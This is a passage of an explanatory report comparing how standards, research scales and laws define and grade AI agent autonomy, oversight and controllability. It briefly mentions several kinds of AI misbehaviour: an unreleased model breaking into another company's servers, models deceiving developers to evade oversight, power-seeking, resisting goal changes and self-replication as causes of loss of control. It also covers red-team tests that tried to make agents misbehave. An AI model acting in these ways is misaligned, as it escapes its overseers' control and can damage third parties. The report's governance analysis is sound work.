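ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, concerns controllability, the property that lets a person or another outside agent intervene in how an AI system works. It covers whether a controller can observe the system's state and change it, how control passes from one party to another, what time and other resources that takes, and what happens if something uncertain occurs during the handover. For the overnight coding agent, the log would help with observation and a stop command would change the state. The handover would include time for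 the programmer to work out what the agent was in the middle of doing. None of this depends on how much the agent can do alone, so a fully automated system can still be highly controllable.

Other standards bodies use "autonomous" more loosely. IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, includes systems that make their own decisions with varying amounts of human intervention. ISO and IEC would call many of these systems heteronomous. In 2019, ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published six categories for the use of AI in running networks, from manual operation to autonomous networks. A network in the top category runs itself but doesn't have to be able to choose a new purpose, so ISO and IEC would call it fully automated.

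### Why regulators could use the driving levels

Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* quotes the head of SAE's J3016 committee as saying that the industry has looked to the levels as a reference to cite in laws, regulations and standards. The US Department of Transportation built the levels into its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, according to Truckinginfo's *SAE International Clarifies Levels of Driving Automation in New Chart*.

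Three features make this possible. The task has a written definition, so officials know what the system is taking over. Each level below 5 applies only within stated conditions, so a company whose system works in one car park cannot fairly claim Level 4 in general. Each level also specifies who must watch the road and who must act when something goes wrong. SAE defines these roles technically and leaves liability to the law, but lawmakers can more easily attach duties to a role that is already defined.

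*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a tenth-anniversary history, describes how the standard began with common technical terms and later expanded to recognise what people do in automated driving.

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) found that policymakers use the levels to explain automation and discuss regulation, but often turn to specific features and requirements when they draft the rules. The owners' manuals it examined, for Level 2 systems from companies including Tesla, Ford and BMW, use each maker's own product names and omit the levels. The evidence is modest, since it comes from one workshop with seven experts based in Europe and an illustrative set of documents.

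### Criticisms of the driving levels

The most common complaint is that people read the numbers as a ranking. Critics cited by Kim and colleagues argue that a scale from 0 to 5 makes progress look like a straight line towards removing the human. Suppliers already advertise "Level 2+" systems. SAE's text explicitly rules out both ranking the levels and adding intermediate ones, but an organisation that numbers its categories from "no" to "full" automation should expect people to rank them.

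Another criticism is that the scale combines the human's role with where the system works. SAE acknowledges this and says it did so for simplicity. Its solution is to state a feature's level together with its operational design domain, a combination it calls a usage specification. This works well for engineers, but news headlines usually give only the level.

The levels also confuse the public, or at least fail to prevent confusion. Before the first Level 3 car reached the European market, 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car, according to research that Kim and colleagues cite. Brand names probably cause much of this confusion, since four of ten vehicles in another study had "pilot" in the name of a Level 2 system. Specialists, for whom SAE wrote the standard, can also disagree about it. Kim and colleagues place lane-keeping assistance at Level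 1, while SAE excludes it as a momentary intervention. Kim and colleagues seem to mean systems that steer continuously to keep a car centred.

A deeper objection is that the scale barely accounts for cooperation, such as a driver and a system steering together through the same wheel. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a journal issue in which human-factors researchers raise wider doubts about using levels to model automation.

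The best defence of SAE's scale is that nobody has found a clearly better one. In one study that Kim and colleagues discuss, researchers looked for clearer names but found none that worked best for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Attempts to adapt the older ten-level scale to driving also led to confusion. Euro NCAP, which rates car safety, uses three modes (assisted, automated and autonomous), although SAE rejects the word "autonomous". Kim and colleagues suggest a detailed scheme for experts, which separates capability and conditions from human responsibility, and a few unnumbered modes for the public. They admit that a perfect taxonomy is unlikely.

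### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Several scales for AI agents borrow from these older ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) traces their lineage to Sheridan and Verplank. But an agent that can take on almost any computer task lacks most of the features that made the driving levels useful.

SAE could define its levels of driving automation by listing the parts of driving and excluding strategic decisions, such as the choice of destination. A general-purpose AI agent has no defined task to break down in this way. It might have to obtain a refund and then build a website, and it often chooses its own intermediate aims, which is the kind of strategic decision SAE excludes.

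Such an agent also has no defined operating conditions. Falconer points out in VentureBeat that its "road" is the whole internet, where sites and services change without notice. SAE expects Level 3 and 4 features to monitor their own limits and not start outside them. An agent can do this only if someone has written the limits in a form that it or its software can check.

An agent's fallback is also less certain than a car's. A car can usually reduce its risk by stopping. An agent often can too, like the coding agent that sat idle until morning, but if it stops halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, it may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. A person may also be unable to take over quickly. A Level 3 user already knows how to drive and can see the road, while someone who takes over a ten-hour software task in its ninth hour may need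 a long time to understand it.

Finally, no single party can assign an agent's level of autonomy. A carmaker designs a driving feature, sets the conditions for its use and tells the buyer what to do, while with an agent, one company may train the model, another may build the software around it and a third may deploy it. The user can then change the setup. When the programmer turned off approvals, any level the model's developer had assigned would have become out of date.

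Narrow agents can have all of these features. ExxonMobil's agent for repairing drilling-sensor data has one job, a known kind of data and a person who approves the consequential steps. A scale like SAE's could describe this agent well, provided the company stated the level for that use and reassessed the level whenever it gave the agent new tools or a new job.

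## How do taxonomies of AI agents grade autonomy?

Between 2023 and 2026, researchers and policy bodies proposed at least eleven scales for the autonomy of AI systems that work with people or on their behalf. Some grade the AI's role, while others grade the user's role, the share of tasks the system does alone, or the permission its owner gives it. Most have five or six levels, but the same coding agent can be at level 2 on one scale and at the top of another. Giving the agent more freedom raises its level on only some of the scales.

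### Eleven scales, with shared ancestors

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a compendium of ways to evaluate agents, presents four autonomy scales side by side. One grades how the agent performs its tasks, one grades the agent's role, and two focus on the user. Three come from researchers, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, published the other.

The true number is higher, because the compendium's section on autonomy leaves out four general scales described below and some more specialised ones. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) has four levels for research agents, based on how well they handle hypotheses, experiments and reasoning. It uses its own scale because general ones cover only how people and agents divide responsibility. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) has three levels, for AI as a tool, a partner and an autonomous agent. The code-based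 method in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* also has its own levels.

The number of autonomy scales depends on what counts as one. Lassiter and Bent treat autonomy as one of five dimensions of being an agent, but they score "volition", which many people would call autonomy, under another dimension, goal-directed behaviour. The volition score runs from 0, for a system that acts only when prompted, to 4, for one that keeps up self-directed activity across different contexts.

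Two of the scales adapt the SAE levels of driving automation, and the liability scale draws on two of the other agent scales. Two scales may therefore give an agent similar grades because they share a source or because one draws on the other.

### Five scales side by side

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposed autonomy levels as part of a scheme for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence. Its levels are defined by the role the AI plays, while Feng and colleagues define theirs by the role the user plays.

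Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) treat autonomy as one of four properties of an agent, along with its generality, the complexity of its goals and its efficacy, or power to affect its surroundings. They grade autonomy by how many tasks the agent can do without involving the person it works for. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025), which is about AI teammates that sometimes ought to refuse an instruction, grades how independently they make decisions. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Hugging Face, rates how far the model controls the program it runs in, from no stars to four.

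| Level | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: tasks done alone | Mirsky: independence from a teammate | Mitchell and colleagues: control of the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | No such level | No such level | Follows a fixed routine, like a factory arm | Has no effect on what the program does next |
| 1 | Tool for routine sub-tasks | Operator, who plans the work and invokes the agent or approves its actions | One | Supports a person's actions, like a grammar checker | Chooses between paths that a programmer wrote |
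| 2 | Consultant, when a person calls on it | Collaborator, who can take over at any time | A range, with a person ready to take over | Does well-defined sub-tasks alone, like a robot vacuum | Chooses a tool and its inputs |
| 3 | Equal collaborator | Consultant, who offers expertise and preferences | Most, with a person's input on critical decisions | Works alone in some conditions and decides when to hand back control, like a surgical robot | Chooses each next step and when to stop |
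| 4 | Expert that leads the work, with human feedback | Approver, who resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | All, in certain circumstances | Works alone continuously within limits, though a person can override it, like a warehouse robot | Writes and runs new code |
| 5 | Fully autonomous | Observer, with a log and an emergency off-switch | All, without oversight or control | Works alone in all conditions, like a digital farm manager | No such level |

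The scales also use the same names for different levels. On the Google DeepMind scale, "consultant" describes an AI at level 2, which helps when asked. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, it describes a user at level 3, who advises an agent that is running the project. Collaboration is level 3 on the Google DeepMind scale and level 2 on the Feng scale, although both levels describe a person and an AI working together.

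Morris and colleagues grade performance separately from autonomy. Their performance levels run from "emerging" AI, which does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better, to "superhuman" AI, which outperforms everyone. Lassiter and Bent describe the autonomy levels as rising with capability. A summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a looser connection, in which greater capability makes new ways of working with people possible but does not determine which one to use. On that reading, a model with superhuman programming skill could still be used as a level 1 tool, so a low autonomy level would not show that a model lacks skill.

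A low level on the scale by Feng and colleagues doesn't guarantee that a person is in charge, because the user can be another AI system. If one AI agent plans every step and a second carries out its instructions, the second is at level 1 even if no human is watching either. An advantage of the scale is that it attaches specific controls to each level. Level 2, for example, requires a way to pass control back and forth and a shared view of progress, and a reviewer can check for both.

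Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their levels from SAE's, so theirs are also hard to apply without a fixed list of tasks. A program that sorts a company's invoices every night without supervision could be level 1, because it automates a single task, or level 5, because that task is its entire job and nobody oversees it. Its level depends on whether "all tasks" means all of the agent's tasks or all those its owner needs done.

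At Mirsky's level 3, a system must also be able to detect when it cannot handle a situation. A surgical robot at this level, for example, stitches a wound alone but calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding. An owner cannot add this ability by changing a setting. Some of the lower levels are harder to tell apart. A grammar checker at level 1 "doesn't change anything unless the user approves", but Mirsky also places checkers that correct errors without asking at level 1. These seem to fit level 2 better, because they act alone on a well-defined sub-task.

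Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents at the highest level of their scale, because a system completely free to write and run code could override human control. In their table, an agent reaches this level if it "creates & executes new code", but in the text it must also do so "beyond predefined constraints". A coding assistant that writes a short test and runs it inside a sealed environment meets the first definition but not the second. The table's definition would therefore put much ordinary programming software at the level they say nobody should develop.

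### A scale for assigning liability

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Smakman, Soder and colleagues, 2024) proposes another scale, to help decide who should be liable when an agent causes harm. It follows British law for self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the driving system when the car drives itself.

The think tank interface published a fuller version with the Ada Lovelace Institute. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Soder, Smakman and colleagues, 2025) sorts agents into five levels by how broad their functions are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how much access they have to outside tools and environments. A user who closely directs a narrow agent can prevent much of the harm it might do, but one who hands an open-ended goal to an agent with full web access has less control, so more of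 the liability should fall on the developers. These include both the company that trained the model and those that built the software around it.

The brief is inconsistent about where liability starts to shift. Its executive summary says responsibility begins to shift towards developers at levels 3 and 4, but its main text says users remain liable at levels 1 to 3 and the shift starts at level 4. The brief offers these only as rules of thumb, but a court using the scale would need to know which applied to a level 3 agent.

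Soder and colleagues also recognise that a simple rule of "less control, less liability" could reward carelessness, because a user might choose the most autonomous agent available to escape blame for its actions. They therefore want users to remain responsible for taking care when deciding to deploy an agent and when overseeing it. This seems right, and it means that an autonomy level can be only one factor in deciding liability.

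### Separate scales for permission and capability

Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use two scales, A1 to A5 for permission and C1 to C5 for capability.

| Level | Permission | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do a bounded task when a person calls on it | Recognise patterns and return results |
| 2 | Advise, while people do everything else | Reason well enough to help with decisions |
| 3 | Carry out a workflow under supervision | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defined |
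| 4 | Pursue a goal within set limits, with nobody approving each step | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal |
| 5 | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand | Run an entire operation independently |

Reviewers are supposed to grade the complete system rather than its parts. In the company's system for repairing drilling data, each agent is at C3. One finds gaps, another investigates the cause and a third starts the repair. Together they can pursue the goal of finding and fixing gaps, so the whole system is at C4.

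A3 allows an action if a person approves it, someone can reverse it, or its harm can be limited in some other way. One A3 agent might ask for approval before every step, while another might never ask because its actions are easy to undo. A reviewer can tell from the level that the company has some protection against mistakes, but not how often a person is involved.

### One coding agent on every scale

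A company might give a coding agent a bug report. The agent plans a fix, edits a separate copy of the code and runs the tests, all in an isolated environment. If it needs a password, it asks for one. When it finishes, it opens a change request, which a person must review and merge into the main version of the software.

A month later, the company lets the agent merge its own changes when the tests pass. The model, its tools and its skill stay the same. It still asks for missing passwords, and a person can still stop it or undo a merge. These are the levels that seem to fit best:

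| Scale | A person must merge | The agent may merge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 0–5 | 4: the AI leads and a person gives feedback | 5: it completes the assigned work alone | Up |
| Feng and colleagues, 1–5 | 4, or 3 if the reviewer regularly guides its work | 4: it still needs help when it is blocked | None, or up from 3 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 1–5 | 3: a person makes the critical decision | 4: it does all the tasks in set circumstances | Up |
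| Mirsky, 0–5 | 2, or 3 if it can judge when to hand back control | 4, or still 2 if it lacks that judgement | Unclear |
| Mitchell and colleagues, 0–4 stars | 4 stars, or 3 if isolation counts as a constraint | The same | None |
| Soder and colleagues, 1–5 | Probably 3 | Probably 4 | Probably up |
| Zheng and colleagues, permission, A1–A5 | A3 | A3 if merges are easy to undo, otherwise A4 | Depends on the consequences |
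| Zheng and colleagues, capability, C1–C5 | C4 | C4 | None |

On the scale by Feng and colleagues, level 5 is for agents that offer the user no means of involvement except an off-switch. An agent that still stops to ask for a password, however rarely, doesn't qualify. Level 4 therefore covers both an agent that needs a person's approval for every task and one that contacts its user twice a year. If a company removes the only decision that a person had to make on every task, the agent may still remain at level 4.

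The star rating also stays the same, but for a different reason. It reflects the model's control over the program, and the model could already choose its own steps and write new code. Permission to merge matters a great deal to the company, but it only adds one more action the model can take and barely changes the program's structure.

On the ExxonMobil permission scale, a coding agent's level depends on what happens after a merge. Zheng and colleagues give changes saved to a code repository as an example of reversible actions, which would keep the agent at A3. But some companies automatically release merged code to customers. If a faulty change deleted customers' records, restoring the old code would not bring them back, so A4 would be more appropriate. Two companies could therefore grant the same permission and correctly assign different levels.

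Mirsky's scale is the hardest to apply because Mirsky presents level 3 as building on level 2 but does not explain whether level 4 requires everything in level 3. With permission to merge, the agent can work continuously within one repository while a person can still override it, which matches level 4. But if each level includes the abilities of those below it, an agent that cannot tell when to ask for help fails level 3 and can be rated no higher than level 2.

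The capability grade stays at C4 because the company changed only a permission. On a single scale, a rise from level 3 to level 4 could also have meant that the model had improved.

### Why equal numbers do not mean equal autonomy

The scales start and end in different places. Four stars is the maximum on Hugging Face's scale, while level 4 is one below the maximum on the others. Rescaling the numbers would fix this, but not the more serious problem that two scales can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

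Suppose a program gives a model a stack of invoices each night, and the model chooses a folder for each one. The owner can read a log and switch the program off but can't otherwise intervene. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, this agent is at level 5 because the owner has so few controls, while the coding agent is at level 4. On the Hugging Face scale, it gets two stars because it only chooses inputs for a tool, while the coding agent gets three or four. The scales rank the two agents in opposite orders, so no table that matches higher levels to more stars can convert between them. A reviewer would have to grade each agent again from its description.

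The highest levels don't match either. A level 5 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale still has an off-switch, and an A5 agent at ExxonMobil must still stay within policies that people wrote. A level 5 agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is subject to neither oversight nor control. A rule that banned "level 5 agents" would cover very different systems depending on the scale.

Sources differ on whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent write that none are yet in operation. Feng and colleagues give two research systems as examples of level 5: Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. The Hugging Face scale, read broadly, counts any agent that writes and runs its own code as fully autonomous, and such agents are in everyday use.

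The scales overlap somewhat in the middle, where several use level 3 for a system that does most of the work while a person contributes important decisions or advice. This overlap may be enough for someone who needs a rough idea of how an agent operates, but it is not enough for a legal duty or a safety rule that begins at a particular level.

### Grading real agents

Feng and colleagues assigned levels to commercial products based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025. They put Microsoft Copilot at level 1 and OpenAI's Operator, which used a web browser on the user's behalf, at level 2. They put GitHub's Copilot agent at level 3 and two other coding agents, Devin and SWE-agent, at level 4. These grades are examples rather than test results, and the products may have changed since. Still, the grades show that agents doing similar work can differ in how they involve the user.

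The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 deployed agents, used the same five levels. It put chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5. It put business agents at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they were running, a difference that a single grade would hide. Feng and colleagues put Operator at level 2, at least two levels below the Index's grades for browser agents. That gap is large enough to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the graders disagreed, because the products and dates differ.

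*Agents of Chaos* (2026) applied Mirsky's scale to agents with their own email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on a computer. Twenty researchers interacted with them over two weeks, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. The study placed the agents at level 2 because level 3 requires an agent to recognise reliably when a situation is beyond it and a person should take over, and these agents did not. They still had enough access to cause serious damage, so level 2 here does not mean low risk. They would have ranked considerably higher on a scale based on what agents are permitted to do.

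Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misunderstood when an agent needed them to take over. A scale that assumes a person is ready to step in may therefore overstate how much oversight there is.

### Measuring what agents do in use

These scales describe an agent's design, abilities or permissions. None of them directly measures how autonomously the agent works in practice, but records of its work can show how often people intervene.

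Anthropic's 2026 study of its agents, described earlier, is the largest example so far. It found that the company's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff were probably more skilled with the agent than most customers, so the figures may not apply to others.

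The study also examined nearly a million tool calls from customers who build on Anthropic's models. Tool calls are the individual actions that agents take through software. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used Claude to make these judgements and could not always see what happened outside its own systems, such as a customer reviewing an agent's work in another program.

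Lassiter and Bent include two simple measures that any company could calculate from its own logs. The intervention rate is the share of tasks in which a person had to approve, undo or correct an action. Interventions per step is the number of interventions divided by the number of steps the agent took.

Suppose the coding agent fixes ten bugs and takes 40 steps on each. While a person must approve every merge, they intervene ten times in 400 steps. After the agent gets permission to merge, a person intervenes only twice, to undo faulty changes.

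| Measure | A person must merge | The agent may merge |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an intervention | 10 of 10, or 100% | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| Interventions per step | 10 of 400, or 2.5% | 2 of 400, or 0.5% |

Both measures fall by four-fifths, although the agent may still be at the same level on Feng and colleagues' scale. The choice of measure also affects how independent the agent seems. From the figures before the change, a reader could conclude either that people supervised everything the agent did or that they hardly ever intervened, depending on which figure they saw. Both figures are correct, so a company that publishes one should explain what it counted.

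A low intervention rate may mean that an agent works well or that people have stopped checking it. Feng and colleagues raise the second possibility when they ask how level 4 agents can avoid "meaningless rubber stamping", in which users approve whatever appears on the screen. Each of those approvals would count as an intervention in a log, so the agent would look more closely supervised than it was.

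### Do independent raters agree?

There seems to be no published test of whether independent reviewers would give the same agent the same level on any of these scales. Zheng and colleagues leave the question to future work, and Soder and colleagues describe putting their levels into practice as a key challenge.

Liu and colleagues use Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels in a risk assessment for companies. The assessment treats levels 1 and 2 as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high, and combines this rating with scores from 1 to 3 on twelve other dimensions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users may interpret the scoring differently and provide detailed descriptions to reduce the problem, but they don't report testing whether users' scores agree.

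Their own examples suggest that the problem is real. The scoring guide gives 3 points for "action authority" to an agent with full authority to execute transactions, and 1 point to an agent that can only read or advise. But the example of a commerce agent, a type that makes purchases and payments, gets 1 point. A score of 3 on any dimension puts an agent in the high-risk tier, so following the guide would have moved this agent from medium to high risk. The expected rating in a table of coding assistants is also low risk for one that only suggests code, but the worked example rates it medium. The examples are only illustrations, but if the scale's designers can depart from it, other users probably will too.

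A proper test would be inexpensive. Several reviewers could grade the same 30 agents from the same documents, without seeing each other's answers. The researchers would then need to allow for agreement by chance, for which statisticians often use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers agreed on 60% of the agents and used all five levels equally often, chance alone would produce 20% agreement, and kappa would be 0.5. If they still agreed on 60% but used only levels 3 and 4, equally often, chance would produce 50% agreement and kappa would fall to 0.2, which is poor. The second case matters because many current agents seem to belong in the middle of these scales.

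Reviewers would probably agree more on some scales than on others. They can look for a takeover button or read the code that runs an agent, so they should often agree about the controls it offers and the steps it can choose. They would have more trouble agreeing on whether an agent hands back control when it should, because they would have to watch it work on problems it cannot solve.

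## Which definitions do laws and government frameworks use?

No major law has adopted any of the autonomy scales that researchers and standards bodies have built. The European Union's AI Act refers to levels of autonomy without listing any. California and New York regulate severe harm that a model causes without human oversight, whatever the model's level of autonomy. The two states and the EU's code of practice let each developer set its own thresholds. Singapore and China have come closer to grading what an agent may do, but in guidance and policy documents rather than statutes.

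### Autonomy in the EU AI Act

The AI Act defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An explanatory recital describes autonomy as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and an ability to operate without human intervention. The Act's definition comes largely from the OECD, which revised its own in 2023. California later used much the same wording in its law on frontier models.

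The definition requires very little independence. Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, the autonomy condition excludes only systems that need full manual involvement, though some simple software, such as basic data processing, is left out on other grounds. A program that generates a recommendation from figures typed in by a clerk meets the condition, because no person specified that exact output. The programmer's coding agent meets it whether she approves every command or none. The definition determines whether the law applies and doesn't distinguish a spam filter from an agent that works alone for days.

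This is almost the opposite of ISO/IEC 22989, which defines a system as autonomous only if it can change its own goals or field of use without outside control. A company using that definition could truthfully say its product has no autonomy, and the product could still be an AI system under the Act.

Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it in a safe state. An agent presumably needs stronger oversight if an employer lets it reject job applicants by itself than if it only ranks them for a recruiter, but the Act has no scale for working out how much stronger.

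The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring. An agent that maintains ordinary business software is usually not high-risk, however independently it works. The Responsible AI Institute's *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?* criticises the Act for focusing on use cases instead of system behaviour, and lists the lack of a standard for autonomy levels among the gaps in current frameworks. The criticism is fair for Article 14, but regulating by purpose has an advantage, because officials can tell that a system screens job applicants more easily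 than they can agree on its level of autonomy.

### The EU code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later, and models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate other models based on criteria that include their level of autonomy and the tools they can use. In these criteria, "level of autonomy" describes a model, whereas in Article 14 it describes a system in its context of use.

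Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

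The code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is nearly the same as OpenAI's definition. It lists possible causes, including deception, power-seeking, resistance to having goals changed, self-improvement and self-replication. Signatories therefore have to consider self-replication as a possible cause of a named risk, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all removed it from their binding thresholds. The code also counts the ability to operate autonomously as a capability, and lists the level of human oversight among the conditions around a model. This comes close to separating autonomous capability from oversight, and is clearer than the Act's wording.

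For each of the four risks, a signatory must define its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and may also refer to its propensities. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory must also justify its criteria and include a safety margin. The three tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follow this pattern.

The code standardises the format of thresholds but does not say where any tier should begin. One company could base its first tier for loss of control on deception in tests, and another on how long a model can work alone. Both could comply, though the same tier number would mean different things at each. The drafters had a reasonable motive for this, since the science is young and a number fixed in 2025 might already be out of date, but it lets companies decide the content of thresholds that are meant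 to constrain them.

The code's requirement of "measurable" is also hard to meet on this subject. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared the requirement with the frameworks that five Western developers had in force in late 2025. It judged Anthropic's and OpenAI's indicators to be mostly qualitative, with no clear mapping to particular tests, except for their highest thresholds for automated AI research. xAI's limit on lying in the MASK benchmark was measurable, but the institute found no link between it and any specific threat scenario or safeguard. It found no published framework for three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

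### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

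- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second item combines exercised autonomy, meaning what a model does, with a lack of oversight while it does it. The model's skill matters only because it makes such an incident foreseeable. A company's permission settings are relevant only if they leave nobody in meaningful control.

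The statute does not define "meaningful". A person who approves every step without reading it is formally overseeing the agent, and many experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically. If an agent stole $1.2 billion while its user clicked "approve" a hundred times, a court would have to decide whether those clicks counted as meaningful oversight.

The list of crimes leaves another gap. Suppose an unattended agent mistakenly destroys records worth $2 billion while tidying up a bank's storage. This is not murder, assault, extortion or theft, and calling the mistake a cyberattack would be a stretch. If the agent had permission to delete files, it did not evade anyone's control either. The definition seems to exclude this kind of accident, although it is one of the more ordinary ways for a highly autonomous system to cause great harm.

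SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds, which may have several tiers, for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also cover safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, internal governance, incident response and the risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The law thus made the developers' voluntary documents mandatory but still lets each company set its own thresholds.

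Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. This part of the law does not define "loss of control", which counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in to another company's servers, like the one by OpenAI's unreleased model at Hugging Face, would not meet that condition if nobody was hurt. It could still be reportable if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

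New York's RAISE Act does not apply until January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, set a harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Its list of safety incidents included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Here "autonomously" means roughly "without being asked", not "without supervision". The phrase would not have covered an agent that worked alone all night on an assigned bug, but it might have covered a chatbot that sent one unrequested email.

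The governor signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments, which the legislature passed in early 2026. The amended law largely follows California's, including its references to unsupervised conduct and evasion of control and its list of what a developer's framework must contain. A single framework could probably satisfy both states. The two laws differ mainly in enforcement. Under the amended act, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California.

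### Anthropic's separate documents

Developers' own policies don't always use the legal definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". In a footnote to version 3.4, Anthropic says that it uses the term in its plain meaning, not a statutory one, and that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". It published the one for California, its Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025.

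The definitions differ widely. For example, a $1.2 billion theft by an unsupervised agent would be large enough for California's definition, but it would not be an existential threat.

The documents differ in subject as well as scale. SB 53 names cyberattacks, but Anthropic's own policy has no threshold for them, so Anthropic covers them in its compliance framework. The policy does have a threshold for automated AI research, which SB 53 does not treat as a catastrophic risk in itself. The policy's sabotage threshold also fits the statute poorly, because it concerns acts that raise the odds of a later catastrophe, while SB 53 counts harm from a single incident. Sabotage might still come under "evading the control" of the developer if it led to enough damage.

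Anthropic keeps its compliance framework separate because it wants its voluntary policy to stay focused on the measures it considers most central, without expanding to "address every obligation we face". This is sensible, since a law's definitions can change for reasons unrelated to safety research. But the separation affects which promises the state can enforce. SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law. The state probably can't enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary policy in the same way, such as delaying development when Anthropic is clearly ahead, although the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

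### Singapore's framework for agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance specifically for companies that deploy agents. LatticeFlow AI, which tests AI systems, lists version 1.5, from June 2026, and divides it into 18 risks and 94 controls.

IMDA treats an agent's level of autonomy as one factor in its risk, along with the scope of its actions and whether they are reversible. LatticeFlow AI's breakdown also includes access to sensitive data and outside systems, the complexity of the task and how much error the field can tolerate. Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. The January edition describes several degrees of involvement, from an agent that proposes while a person operates to one that operates while a person observes. These closely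 resemble the user roles that Feng and colleagues proposed, so Singapore's vocabulary comes from research on agents and takes little from the developers' safety frameworks.

The Singapore framework treats autonomy and reversibility as separate factors. This avoids a problem with ExxonMobil's permission scale, which combines permission and reversibility in one level. If a company let its coding agent merge its own changes, an assessor using the Singapore framework would record more autonomy, but would record less reversibility only if merged code went straight to customers.

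IMDA's first recommendation is to limit what an agent can affect, for instance by restricting its tools and giving it an identity that makes its actions traceable. The second is to make people meaningfully accountable for it. The framework is voluntary and has no level at which a particular control becomes compulsory, so each company decides how much autonomy to allow.

### China's framework and its rules for agents

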